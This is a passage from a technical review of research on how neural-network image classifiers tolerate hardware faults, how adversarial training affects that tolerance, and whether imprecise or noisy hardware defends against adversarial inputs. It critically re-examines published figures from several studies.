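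For DeepBaR, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues retrained one infected network, a VGG-19 with the owl as its target, on 1,000 of the altered pictures together with ordinary ones. The attack's success rate fell to 5.3%. They measured this with a set of about 3,000 altered pictures and do not describe computing new ones against the retrained network, which an adaptive attacker would do first.

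## Experiments that combine faults with adversarial inputs

Most of the attacks in the previous section damaged a network's weights and were tested on ordinary pictures, whereas adversarial training protects an intact network against altered pictures. A network in use could face damage and altered pictures at the same time, and a defence against one might weaken it against the other. Researchers have therefore studied the two problems together, and there is fair evidence that adversarial training makes networks less tolerant of faults. They have also asked whether a fault and an attack together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but the answer is much less certain.

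### The gap between training and test accuracy

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, trained image classifiers in three ways. Natural training used only clean pictures. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, used a loss with two parts:

loss = classification loss on x + max over allowed x′ of KL(F(x), F(x′))

Here x′ is an altered copy of the picture x, F gives the network's probabilities for the classes, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second part is large if a permitted change to the picture can change the output a lot. The third method, Tikhonov regularization, adds a penalty to the loss, usually on large weights. An older theorem shows that adding a little random noise to the inputs during training has the same effect, so this method was included to compare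 random noise with noise that an attacker chooses.

Their main measure did not involve any faults. It was the generalization gap, a network's accuracy on the training pictures minus its accuracy on new ones. Earlier researchers had found that networks with a small gap also tend to tolerate faults, so Duddu and colleagues used the gap as a proxy for fault tolerance. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

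| Training method | Gap (points) | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | 6.95 | 82.24% | 89.19% |
| Natural | 9.26 | 86.24% | 95.50% |
| TRADES | 17.22 | 76.04% | 93.26% |

They concluded that adversarial training makes networks less fault tolerant because it makes them overfit (follow the training pictures too closely). However, the 17.22-point gap was for a network trained on changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. With a limit of 4/255 the gap was 10.97 points, and with 2/255 it was 8.19, smaller than after natural training. By this measure, mild adversarial training would make a network more fault tolerant.

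On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the gap between accuracy on training pictures and accuracy on new ones barely differed between natural and adversarial training. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the gap was 8.60 points after natural training and 8.83 after TRADES. Another part of the paper reports a gap of 9.98 for the same design trained naturally, so the two natural versions differed far more from each other than natural training did from TRADES. For a convolutional network, the gap was 8.01 after natural training and 8.86 after adversarial training, according to the paper's table, though the text gives 8.01 as the adversarially trained network's gap. The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate on new pictures, 90.73% against 90.59%, and its gap was larger only because its accuracy on the training pictures was a point higher.

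A more basic problem is that two networks with the same gap can have very different fault tolerance. Splitting each hidden neuron into four, as in the first section, leaves every answer and therefore the gap unchanged, but a single crash then does only a quarter of the damage. The gap therefore does not measure fault tolerance, though the two may be correlated in some groups of networks.

### Faults injected into the trained networks

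Duddu and colleagues also compared the spread of the weights, on the theory that a network with very unequal weights depends too much on a few neurons. The standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 after TRADES and 0.032 after Tikhonov regularization in the CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.179 and 0.024 in the FashionMNIST networks. A penalty on large weights would produce such a difference by itself, and the paper gives no figure for natural training.

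The spread also depends on the scale of the weights, which need not affect fault tolerance. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and biases in one layer and halving the weights in the next leaves every answer unchanged. A weight stuck at zero then has the same effect on the output as before, although the spread has changed.

The most direct test fixed randomly chosen weights at zero. As the share of faulty weights rose from 50% to 90%, the regularized network lost 1.14 points of accuracy and the adversarially trained one lost 26.93. The paper again reports no result for a naturally trained network, so the difference may have arisen because regularization increased fault tolerance, not because adversarial training reduced it. Regularization could plausibly have this effect because a penalty on large weights leaves many weights close to zero, and fixing those at zero changes little.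 It would not give the same advantage if a bit flip made those weights enormous.

The two figures also don't show how much accuracy the network had lost by the time 50% of its weights were faulty. If it had already lost most of its accuracy by then, it could lose little more by 90%. The test used only clean images, so despite the paper's title, it does not show what happens when faults and attacks coincide.

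### A privacy bound that does not limit fault damage

The same paper proposed another way to make networks fault tolerant, borrowed from the protection of personal data. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one entry in the data hardly changes the probability of any result:

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

D and D′ are data sets that differ in one entry, M is the training method and O is any set of possible results. A small ε means strong privacy. This ε is unrelated to the ε that limits changes to a picture. To keep ε small, the training program caps each picture's influence on the gradient and adds random noise.

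Duddu and colleagues found that stronger privacy narrowed the gap. In a convolutional network for FashionMNIST, the gap was 4.40 points with ε at two million, which is practically no privacy, and 0.75 points with ε at 0.49. But accuracy on new images fell from 89.81% to 76.09%. Tikhonov regularization achieved a gap of 0.69 points and kept accuracy at 89.43%.

They also state a theorem that the gap is at most

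e^ε − 1 + δ

With ε = 0.49 and a negligible δ, the limit on the gap is 0.63, or 63 percentage points, compared with the measured 0.75. At ε = 0.69 the limit reaches 1, or 100 points, which is the largest possible gap. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for higher values of ε, including three of the four settings in the experiment. For ε = 2.97 the limit is about 1,850 points.

Even a small limit would apply only to the gap. The proof does not extend it to faults. The argument for doing so is that privacy and fault tolerance are both forms of stability, but privacy concerns the effect of changing the training data, while a fault changes the network after training.

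### Comparisons with naturally trained networks

Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, included the natural baseline. They simulated memory crossbars, which are analogue chips that store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the currents through the devices add up along a shared wire:

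I_j = Σ V_i · G_ij

where V_i is the voltage for input i, G_ij the conductance that stands for a weight and I_j the total current. This is the weighted sum that a neuron needs, and the chip obtains it in a single step. But resistance in the wires and other imperfections make the currents inaccurate, by 14% on average in a simulated crossbar of 32 by 32 devices and by 26% in one of 64 by 64. Unlike a bit flip, this kind of fault disturbs nearly every calculation by a moderate amount.

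The team used a ten-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, each in a narrow version and one four times as wide. They trained every design once on clean pictures and four times on PGD pictures, with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255. On clean test pictures, the naturally trained networks lost an average of 3.4 points of accuracy with the smaller crossbar and 6.4 with the larger one. The adversarially trained networks lost an average of 6.2 and 10.3 points. Tao and colleagues describe this as twice the loss, although the ratios are 1.8 and 1.6. The adversarially trained networks also started with lower accuracy, so they lost an even larger share of their starting accuracy.

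Raising the limit used in adversarial training did not always increase the loss. On the larger crossbar, the narrow CIFAR-10 network lost 3.34 points after natural training, 8.57 after adversarial training with a limit of 2/255, and 5.95 with a limit of 6/255. Each setting had only one trained network, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance. The study is still the best evidence so far that adversarial training reduces fault tolerance, because it covers four designs and compares each with a naturally trained version.

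In *Mind the Scaling Factors*, Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues reached the same conclusion for errors in a chip's calculations. Their adversarially trained convolutional networks were more likely to fail than naturally trained ones. The researchers traced this to large scale factors. As with the weights in LEAN, the largest value in a layer sets the scale factor, so a larger maximum makes every bit flip in that layer more damaging.

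Adding weight decay to adversarial training shrank the scale factors and made a 56-layer network 25% more resilient to faults in its activations, without reducing its accuracy on clean or adversarial pictures. Some of the difference in fault resilience between natural and adversarial training may therefore come from the size of the numbers in the network, which engineers can control separately.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) made the most recent comparison in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, both naturally and adversarially, and then fixed a growing number of randomly chosen weights at zero. On clean digits, the adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy at a lower fault rate than the natural one, and the gap between them became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty.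 The natural version was trained for ten passes through the data and the adversarial version for another five, so the two differed in the amount of training as well as the kind of training images.

### Why adversarial training might reduce fault tolerance

Duddu and colleagues' overfitting explanation is doubtful because it rests on the generalization gap. Their other explanation, that the networks depend too heavily on a few large weights, is more plausible. Segee's sine network failed for this reason. But nobody in these studies checked whether the adversarially trained networks failed when those weights did.

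Tao and colleagues found that in the later layers of their networks, crossbar errors were larger relative to the correct signal after adversarial training than after natural training. They also measured how well each layer of the intact networks passes on its normal inputs compared with random noise. In the later layers of the adversarially trained networks, the signal had a smaller advantage over the noise, and the ReLU steps removed less of their input. Some of these differences were small. One measure for the last two convolutional layers averaged 0.1325 in a naturally trained network and 0.1304 in an adversarially trained one.

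They relate this to how the loss varies with the weights. Small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly at a sharp minimum but hardly at all at a flat one. According to the work they cite, adversarial training tends to end at sharper minima. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) also connects flatness with robustness to weight changes, and notes that few researchers had studied that robustness explicitly.

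If sharpness is the cause, it should be possible to train against it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a method that does so by looking for the worst change to the weights as well as to the pictures:

min over w of [ max over allowed v of ρ(w + v) ]

where w stands for the weights, v for the change to them and ρ for the loss on adversarial pictures. The limit on v in each layer is proportional to the size of that layer's weights. The aim is to make the network resist attacks on new pictures better, not to make it survive broken hardware, and the method prepares it only for small changes. It does suggest that resistance to altered inputs and to slightly altered weights can go together.

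Dangarikar and Merkel offer a geometric explanation as a hypothesis, which their results do not prove. They suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another, away from the training examples. Faults then push the boundary back towards those examples, so smaller changes to a picture are enough to cross it. This would explain why a damaged network loses its protection against attacks. It would explain why the network does worse than a naturally trained one on clean pictures only if faults moved the boundary closer to the training examples than natural training would have put it.

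Another possible explanation is that adversarially trained networks have less spare capacity than naturally trained networks of the same size, so losing weights harms them more. Mądry and colleagues had found that a network needs to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify clean pictures. In the crossbar study, the largest loss among the adversarially trained networks was in a narrow one, while the largest among the naturally trained networks was in a wide one. This fits the explanation, but two extreme cases are weak evidence.

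### Attacks on the weights and the input at once

None of the experiments so far optimised the damage and the altered picture together. Tsai and colleagues, whose joint bound appeared among the proofs, extended PGD to do this. At each step, their attack changes the pixels as ordinary PGD does and treats the weights in the same way:

W ← clip( W + α_W · sign(∇_W L) )

Here α_W is the step size for the weights, and clip brings any weight that has passed its limit back within it. They attacked small MNIST networks, with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, for 100 steps, using step sizes of 0.0005 for the weights and 0.01 for the pixels. For each network they mapped accuracy against the pixel limit and the weight limit, and summarised the map with an area score, which is higher if accuracy holds up under more combinations of limits.

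Adversarial training with altered pictures again made the network less robust to weight changes than a standard one. Training with a penalty for sensitivity to the weights helped only slightly against altered pictures. The best network combined adversarial training with a penalty based on the team's bound on weight changes, and its area score was about 24% higher than with adversarial training alone. It also did better than a network trained with penalties for changes to the weights and to the pictures but without adversarial training.

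The 24% is hard to credit to the penalty alone, because the team also changed the strength of the adversarial training. They trained the plain version on pixel changes of up to 0.09 and the two versions with the penalty on changes of up to 0.08 and 0.03. The percentage also depends on which limits the map covers, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs. It is also unclear whether the attack had to find one set of damaged weights for the whole test set or could choose a new set for each group of pictures. Choosing a new set for each group would give the attacker more power than a hardware fault does, because real damage stays the same when the picture changes.

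These weight changes also differ a great deal from most hardware faults. A network of this design has about 111,000 weights, and a limit of 0.01 lets the attacker change every one of them by up to that amount. For a digit with 100 fully bright pixels, that can shift the sum of every neuron in the first layer by 1.0. Flipping the top bit of a single eight-bit weight with a scale of 0.01 shifts one neuron's sum by up to 1.28 and does not affect the layer's other 127 neurons. The attack took 100 steps of 0.0005, so it could not move a weight by more than 0.05 and did not test faults as large as that bit flip. A network that resists small changes to all its weights may therefore still fail when one weight changes a lot. Tolerating a few dead weights also may not protect a network when all its weights drift.

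### Whether the combined loss exceeds the sum

To find out whether faults and attacks make each other worse, one needs a network's accuracy in four conditions: undisturbed (A₀), with faults alone (A_f), under attack alone (A_a) and with both (A_fa). The excess loss is the combined loss minus the two separate losses:

excess = (A₀ − A_fa) − (A₀ − A_f) − (A₀ − A_a) = A_f + A_a − A₀ − A_fa

It is positive if faults and attacks make each other worse, and zero if their effects simply add up.

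Dangarikar and Merkel report that their adversarially trained MNIST network scored 98.35% on clean digits. With 40% of its weights stuck at zero, it scored 70.41%, a loss of 27.94 points. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the intact network scored 91.17%, a loss of 7.18 points. With both the faults and the attack, it scored 60.47%, a loss of 37.88 points, which is 2.76 more than the sum of the separate losses. The attack lowered the damaged network's accuracy by 9.94 points, compared with 7.18 for the intact network.

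They did the same for networks from which they had first pruned (permanently removed) 20% to 80% of the weights. The excess is positive in every row:

| Weights pruned | Clean | 40% faults | PGD attack | Both | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% | 70.41% | 91.17% | 60.47% | 2.76 |
| 20% | 98.35% | 80.89% | 92.25% | 71.07% | 3.72 |
| 40% | 98.32% | 93.60% | 91.26% | 81.07% | 5.47 |
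| 60% | 98.39% | 89.10% | 92.32% | 78.95% | 4.08 |
| 80% | 98.33% | 72.36% | 89.59% | 54.82% | 8.80 |

These averages come from only five runs. For the unpruned network with faults, the standard deviation was 31.10 points on clean digits and 29.54 under attack, so each average is uncertain by roughly 13 or 14 points, several times the excess of 2.76. The excess may be less uncertain than the averages, because a run with an especially damaging set of faults would do badly both with and without the attack, and the effect would partly cancel in the subtraction. Checking this would require calculating the excess separately for each run, which the published averages don't allow.

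The row with 40% pruning is more informative because its runs varied less, with standard deviations of 1.36 and 4.67 points for the damaged networks. If the four averages are independent, the excess of 5.47 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points. This result and the positive sign in all five rows are a reasonable hint that faults made the attack more effective, but only a hint, because they come from one small design and one easy task.

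The faults and the attack together reduced accuracy more than expected, whether their separate effects are added in percentage points or multiplied as fractions. The faults alone left the unpruned network with 71.6% of its original accuracy, and the attack alone left it with 92.7%. Multiplying the original accuracy by both fractions gives an expected accuracy of 65.3%, and the measured accuracy was 4.8 points lower.

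The attack on the damaged networks may also have been too weak. PGD can make any change that FGSM makes, so a PGD attack that found the worst case would reduce accuracy at least as much. But with 40% faults, FGSM reduced the unpruned network's accuracy to 59.18%, slightly below the 60.47% for PGD. PGD may have got stuck before finding the worst case, or the two tests may have used different faults. Dangarikar and Merkel do not say whether they recomputed the altered digits after each round of damage. If they did not, a better attack could have produced a larger excess.

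The calculation stops working when a disturbance removes nearly all the accuracy. With 80% of its weights faulty, the unpruned network scored 11.80% on clean digits and 11.33% under PGD, where guessing gives about 10%. The excess is then −6.71 points because the faults had left almost no accuracy for the attack to remove, not because they protected the network from it.

The crossbar study gives a negative excess for a different reason. Tao and colleagues computed every attack against the exact digital network, so the crossbar's errors made the attacks less effective. One network, trained with a limit of 2/255, scored 84.55% on an exact digital computer and 75.98% on the larger crossbar. A PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 lowered its accuracy to 16.2% on the computer and 27.79% on the crossbar, so the excess is −20.16 points. The excess is negative in all 48 combinations of network, attack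 and crossbar that they list in detail. Its sign may therefore depend less on the network than on whether the attacker knows about the faults.

### Pruning and faults

Dangarikar and Merkel removed the smallest weights from networks, retrained them, and found no significant increase in sensitivity to faults, even though pruning removes weights that a network might have relied on when others failed. They cite a similar 1991 result from Segee and Carter, who found that pruning made little difference to how well a network survived the loss of a single weight.

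With so few runs, however, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that pruning has no effect. At 40% faults, the unpruned networks kept 70.41% accuracy on average, and those with 40% of their weights pruned kept 93.60%. This 23-point difference would matter a great deal if it were real, but it is less than twice the uncertainty in the unpruned networks' average. Networks with 40% and 60% pruning did better than those with less or more, so accuracy did not fall steadily as pruning increased.

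The fault rates are also percentages of the weights that remain after pruning. If a network starts with 100,000 weights, a 40% fault rate disables 40,000 of them without pruning. After 80% pruning, 20,000 weights are left, and the same rate disables 8,000. Comparing the two networks at the same rate is fair if every memory cell has the same chance of failing, because the smaller network then suffers fewer faults. It is unfair if an attacker can cause a fixed number of faults, because 8,000 faults would disable 40% of the pruned network's weights but only 8% of the original network's.

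Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues had found that a single bit flip did more damage, on average, to a pruned network than to the full one. The two results are compatible because they held the number of faults constant, while the other study held the proportion of faulty weights constant. The type of fault also matters, because getting stuck at zero barely changes a weight that is already close to zero, and those are the weights that pruning removes. Dangarikar and Merkel acknowledge that weights stuck at one might do more harm and leave them for later work.

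### An experiment that could answer both questions

A better experiment would test every network with and without faults, on both clean and attacked inputs, and over a range of fault and attack strengths. The range is needed because adversarially trained and natural networks fail at very different strengths. In the crossbar study, a PGD attack with a limit of only 2/255 lowered a natural CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1.02% even on exact hardware. Faults can't lower that accuracy much further, so a fair comparison needs a weaker attack for the natural network.

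Experiments should also include realistic fault rates. Testing with 40% of the weights stuck at zero is severe, whereas in the random-fault experiments one flip per 100,000 bits was enough to ruin some floating-point networks. Bit flips, stuck weights and small errors in every calculation need separate tests because a network can tolerate one and fail under another.

The naturally and adversarially trained networks would have the same design, number of training passes and penalty on large weights. A second naturally trained network that starts from the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one would also help. Comparing these networks would show whether adversarial training itself reduces fault tolerance or whether larger weights, longer training or lower initial accuracy is responsible.

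For each damaged network, the experimenter would compute new adversarial inputs with full knowledge of the damage, and also test the inputs computed for the intact network. If only the older inputs fail to fool the damaged network, the faults have blocked that particular attack without making the network safer. A stronger test would also let the attacker choose the faults, as Tsai and colleagues did for small changes, but would limit the attacker to the few large changes possible in real memory.

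Five sets of random faults are too few to measure average accuracy precisely or to find rare failures reliably. If accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 30 points, it takes about 384 sets to measure the average to within 3 points. *Rotated Robustness* tested 500 sets of random bit flips in OPT-125M, at a rate of three per 10,000 bits. Of these, 26 ruined the model's predictions, while most of the others did little harm. At that failure rate, an experiment with five sets would have a 77% chance of missing every such failure, and 57 sets would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Experimenters can show these failures by calculating the excess loss for each set and reporting the whole distribution, including the worst cases.

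Each design would also need several independently trained networks, because testing many sets of faults in one network shows only how that network behaves. Finally, the designs would need to include more than the convolutional and small fully connected networks used in these studies. None of the studies tested a transformer with faults and adversarial inputs together, so it is unknown whether their results apply to language models.

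## Tests of hardware errors as a defence against adversarial inputs

Several teams have proposed using hardware errors as a defence against adversarial inputs. An adversarial input that fools an exact network often fails on a chip that computes slightly different numbers, as happened in the crossbar study by Tao and colleagues. Imprecise chips also use less energy, so the protection might add little overhead. However, most of the evidence comes from tests with attackers who did not account for the chip's errors. Some protection remained in the few tests with better-informed attackers, but those tests left out a step needed to show whether the protection is real.

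Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until the exact network scores "speed limit" 0.05 above "stop". If the chip's errors move the gap by 0.1 in favour of "stop", the attack fails. The original picture had a margin of 1.3, so errors of this size can't change its class. Small errors are therefore far more likely to change the class of an adversarial input that has only just crossed the decision boundary than that of an ordinary input. The attacker can respond by altering the picture further, for example until "speed limit" leads by 0.5, so an attack that stops at the smallest successful change is a poor test of this defence.

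Some chips make the same error every time they process the same numbers, so the attacker faces a single, slightly different network. On other chips the errors vary from run to run, which also makes the gradient noisy.

### Attackers without the hardware

Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Approximation*, simulated a multiplier with a simplified circuit. Multipliers are built from full adders, which normally add two bits, A and B, and a carry bit from the neighbouring column. The simplified adder ignores the incoming carry, returns B as the sum and passes A on as the new carry. If A is 1 and the other two bits are 0, it returns 2 (binary 10) instead of 1. They used these adders only for the fraction part of 32-bit numbers, because errors in the exponent could be enormous. The products were still wrong by 33% on average, and 96% of them were too large in magnitude.

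They put the multiplier into the convolutional layers of two trained networks, LeNet-5 for MNIST digits and AlexNet for CIFAR-10, without retraining them. They then tested the modified networks on adversarial inputs from eight attacks, using only inputs that had fooled the exact networks. On the approximate LeNet-5, 28% of the PGD inputs still worked, as did 12% of the FGSM inputs and 1% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful change. On AlexNet, between 12% and 38% worked, depending on the attack. Later that year, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for simulated analogue chips in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*.

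A year later, in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) found cases where approximation made the same kind of attack more harmful. They tried eight approximate multipliers in LeNet-5 and computed every attack on the exact version. A PGD attack with a limit of 0.05 lowered accuracy from 98% to 97% in the exact network and from 93% to 70% in one approximate network. With a similar attack and a limit of 0.2, accuracy fell to 54% in the exact network and from 90% to 23% in another approximate one.

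The most striking figure reported is the approximate network's 53% accuracy loss under an attack that lowered the exact network's accuracy by only 0.06%. In the results grid, the approximate network's accuracy falls 48 points, from 93% to 45%, so the 53% seems to be measured from the exact network's 98%. The attack only reduces the image's contrast and doesn't use the gradient. The result shows that this approximate network handled faint digits badly, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to carefully computed changes.

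The two studies used different multipliers, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The two most accurate multipliers that Siddique and Hoque tested behaved almost like the exact one under attack, and the less accurate ones mostly did worse. The errors in *Defensive Approximation* were much larger and nearly always enlarged the product. Approximation therefore doesn't generally protect a network, even against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

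Lowering a chip's supply voltage is another way to cause errors while saving energy. Signals then travel more slowly through the circuits, and a result that arrives too late can contain flipped bits. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) proposed two defences based on these errors. The first runs the network only at low voltage, where the errors may restore the right answer. The second also runs it at normal voltage and flags the input as adversarial if the two answers differ.

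The results are averages over ten attacks or variants, with 100 adversarial pictures for each. Running at low voltage alone corrected about half of the pictures, and comparing the two runs detected 77% of them on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 pictures and 90% on VGG16 with ImageNet pictures. FGSM, the simplest attack, was among the hardest to undo. In one typical setting on VGG16, the defence corrected only 10% of the FGSM pictures, compared with about 65% for one version of the Carlini and Wagner attack.

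These results come from random bit flips that the team injected into the arithmetic units, rather than from real low-voltage errors, and most of the tests were done in software. When the team lowered the voltage on their test board far enough to cause errors, the software that controlled the network kept crashing, because its processor shared the same power supply. The results are reasonable evidence about random bit flips, but an actual chip might produce errors in a different pattern.

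### Attackers who can query the hardware

In a second test by Guesmi and colleagues, the attacker didn't need to know how the chip worked, only to send it pictures and see its answers. The attacker trained a substitute network on the approximate LeNet-5's answers and then attacked the substitute. Between 0% and 27% of the resulting pictures fooled the approximate network. The same procedure fooled the exact LeNet-5 100% of the time with all eight attacks.

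A perfect score is surprising, because attacks computed on a substitute usually fail on some pictures. If the team counted only pictures that had already fooled the exact network, the comparison favours the approximate network. Two of the attacks need only a network's outputs, so an attacker could run them directly on the approximate hardware. The study ran them on the substitute, which makes them weaker.

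Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran the first test on a real analogue chip, described in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*. The IBM chip stores weights in crossbars of phase-change memory cells, whose electrical resistance changes when they are heated. Writing a weight leaves a small error that stays until the weight is rewritten, and each read adds a new error. The team ran a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 on the chip and attacked it with PGD, with Square, which tries random square patches, and with OnePixel, which changes very few pixels.

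When they computed the attacks on a simulation of the chip, all three succeeded less often on the real chip than comparable attacks did on an exact network or a simulated digital chip. They then let OnePixel use the real chip's outputs during its search, which made it more effective than using the simulation, but it still succeeded less often than on the digital chip.

Square and OnePixel don't use gradients, so a noisy gradient can't explain their lower success. But noise can still mislead them, because both keep a change if it seems to help, and noise can make a useless change look useful. An attacker who can query the chip freely can reduce the noise by submitting each candidate many times and averaging the scores. Averaging 100 submissions reduces independent noise to a tenth of its size.

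Noise also gives the attacker more chances to succeed with the same picture. If the chip misclassifies an altered picture in 30% of runs and the errors are independent, submitting it five times gives an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one wrong answer. A success rate measured on single runs therefore understates the danger in any system where one wrong answer is enough for the attack to succeed.

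### How noise can hide a weakness

Gradient attacks fail if they cannot find the direction in which the loss rises, even when a slightly altered picture would fool the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this problem obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a major conference that year relied on it, and showed that attackers can get around such defences.

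*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: the gradient can be missing or wrong, random, or too large or small to be useful. An approximate multiplier may make the gradient missing or wrong, because its errors jump as the inputs change, and a noisy analogue chip may make it random. *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight*, which presents analogue computing as a possible defence, points out that the hardware's imperfections interfere with computing the exact gradient. This makes adversarial inputs harder to find, but it doesn't show that fewer of them exist.

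If the noise varies from run to run, averaging can separate the two explanations. The attacker simulates the noisy network, or measures it, and runs the same picture through it k times. Each run has its own noise ξᵢ and gives a slightly different gradient. The attacker averages the k gradients,

g = (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y, ξᵢ)

and uses the sign of g for one PGD step. The next step repeats this with new noise. Averaging works because the expected value of the gradients is the gradient of the expected loss, which is what an attacker facing unpredictable noise wants to raise.

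Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the loss with an average slope of 0.1, but each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the measured slope. A single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. If every pixel is like this, the wrong steps cancel most of the right ones, and a one-step attack has about 16% of its full effect on average. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, so the sign is right 98% of the time and the attack has about 95% of its full effect. An attack that takes many small steps also averages out some of the noise, because the noise is different at each step.

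The experimenter increases k until the attack stops improving and then tests the altered pictures on fresh runs. If accuracy collapses, the noise had only hidden the gradient. If accuracy stays well above that of the same network without noise, the noise probably does protect the network, though a better attack could still exist.

Averaging over several runs does not help the attacker when the errors are the same each time. For an approximate multiplier, the attacker can instead compute the network's output with the errors but calculate the gradient as if the multiplier were exact. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it changes smoothly and usually points in a useful direction.

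Simpler checks are less reliable. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one warning sign that a defence relies on hidden gradients is that attacks without access to the network succeed where attacks with full access fail. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence based on noise can pass the usual five checks of this kind and still rely on hidden gradients.

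None of the main hardware studies describes averaging several gradients at each step. Guesmi and colleagues had no reason to, since their errors were the same on every run. Majumdar and colleagues came closer by adding random noise to the network while computing an attack. Lammie and colleagues averaged out some of the noise in their estimates of the weights, but not in the gradients.

### Attackers who can model the errors

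When Guesmi and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the approximate LeNet-5, the network could still be fooled, but it took larger changes to the pictures than the exact network did. The altered pictures were noisier by 4 decibels for the attack by Carlini and Wagner and by 7.8 decibels for DeepFool, another attack that looks for a small change. These differences correspond to typical pixel changes about 1.6 and 2.5 times as large.

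Even this advantage is uncertain. The team tested only a few pictures, because simulating the multiplier was so slow that generating a single adversarial input took five to six days. The size of the advantage also depended on the attack, which suggests that part of it came from attacks failing to find adversarial inputs that exist. The team doesn't report results for the smooth-gradient attack described above.

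They attribute the protection to the network's greater confidence. On the approximate network, 74.5% of test digits had a gap of more than 0.8 between the probabilities of the top two classes, compared with less than 20% on the exact one. But a multiplier that enlarges products can raise confidence without making the network harder to fool. For example, if only two classes matter and every score doubles, a margin of 1.3 between their scores becomes 2.6, and the top class's probability rises from 79% to 93%. The decision boundary doesn't move, so the attacker still needs to change the input by the same amount.

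The best-informed attacker against the low-voltage defence could use a device with the same defence but a different pattern of errors. With errors in 0.2% of the results, the defence detected 81% of this attacker's pictures and 88% of those from an attacker who added random noise. At an error rate of 2%, it detected all of them but also rejected about 20% of ordinary pictures.

Majumdar and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the victim's errors. They note that low-voltage errors recur in the same places on the same chip, and they retrain the network for each device accordingly. An attacker who measured that chip would then face a nearly fixed network, with little randomness left to average out. To escape detection, the attacker would look for an image that gives the same wrong class at both voltages, for example by running PGD on the sum of the two losses.

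The strongest test of this kind is the PGD attack that Lammie and colleagues ran with full access to their chip. They sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar, recorded the outputs and solved for the weights that best explained them:

Ĝ = argmin over G of Σ ‖G·x_b − y_b‖

where x_b is an input and y_b the noisy output. A crossbar has 256 inputs, so there are about eight measurements for each unknown weight, which averages out part of the reading noise. They built a software copy of the network from these weights, inserted the values that the chip had actually computed for the picture, and used the copy to get the gradient for the next step.

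On 1,000 test images, this attack worked better than PGD on the simulated chip, so some of the earlier protection had come from the attacker's imperfect model. It still succeeded less often than PGD on the digital chip, which ran a network with the same noise training. But each step of the attack relied on the outputs of one noisy run. Repeating the test with averaged gradients would show how much of the remaining difference is real.

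In their simulations, noise fixed once, when the chip stores its weights, gave as much protection as noise that changed from run to run. This is puzzling because, if the attacker had used the same fixed noise as the test, PGD would have been attacking an ordinary network with an exact gradient. The result is easier to explain if the tests drew new fixed noise after the attack was ready, so that the altered pictures were tested on a different network. The paper does not make clear which happened.

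Hardware noise may limit even a well-informed attacker. Lammie and colleagues point out that inputs made for one noisy chip are specific to that chip, so an attacker cannot easily reuse them against thousands of devices. The low-voltage defence might have the same advantage, but an approximate multiplier does not, because every copy of the design makes the same errors.

### The cost in clean accuracy

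In the original study, the approximate multiplier lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 97.93% to 97.67% for LeNet-5 (although the text gives a drop of only 0.01%) and from 81% to 80% for AlexNet. The least accurate multipliers that Siddique and Hoque kept lowered LeNet-5's accuracy by up to 8 points without reliably protecting it.

Detection at low voltage also produces false alarms. In one ImageNet test, the defence detected 85.2% of adversarial pictures and accepted 92.93% of ordinary ones. If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, the defence would flag about 83 ordinary pictures for every adversarial one it caught. Running the network twice takes 70% more energy, while running it only at low voltage saves about 30%.

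On the analogue chip, clean accuracy fell from 88.42% to 84.31%. Retraining the network with simulated noise accounted for 0.62 points of this loss, and the chip for the rest. The loss may grow over time because the conductances slowly drift. In a simulation, accuracy dropped from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and to 80.87% after a week. Simulated weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 points gave much less protection than the chip did. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers make the devices more precise.

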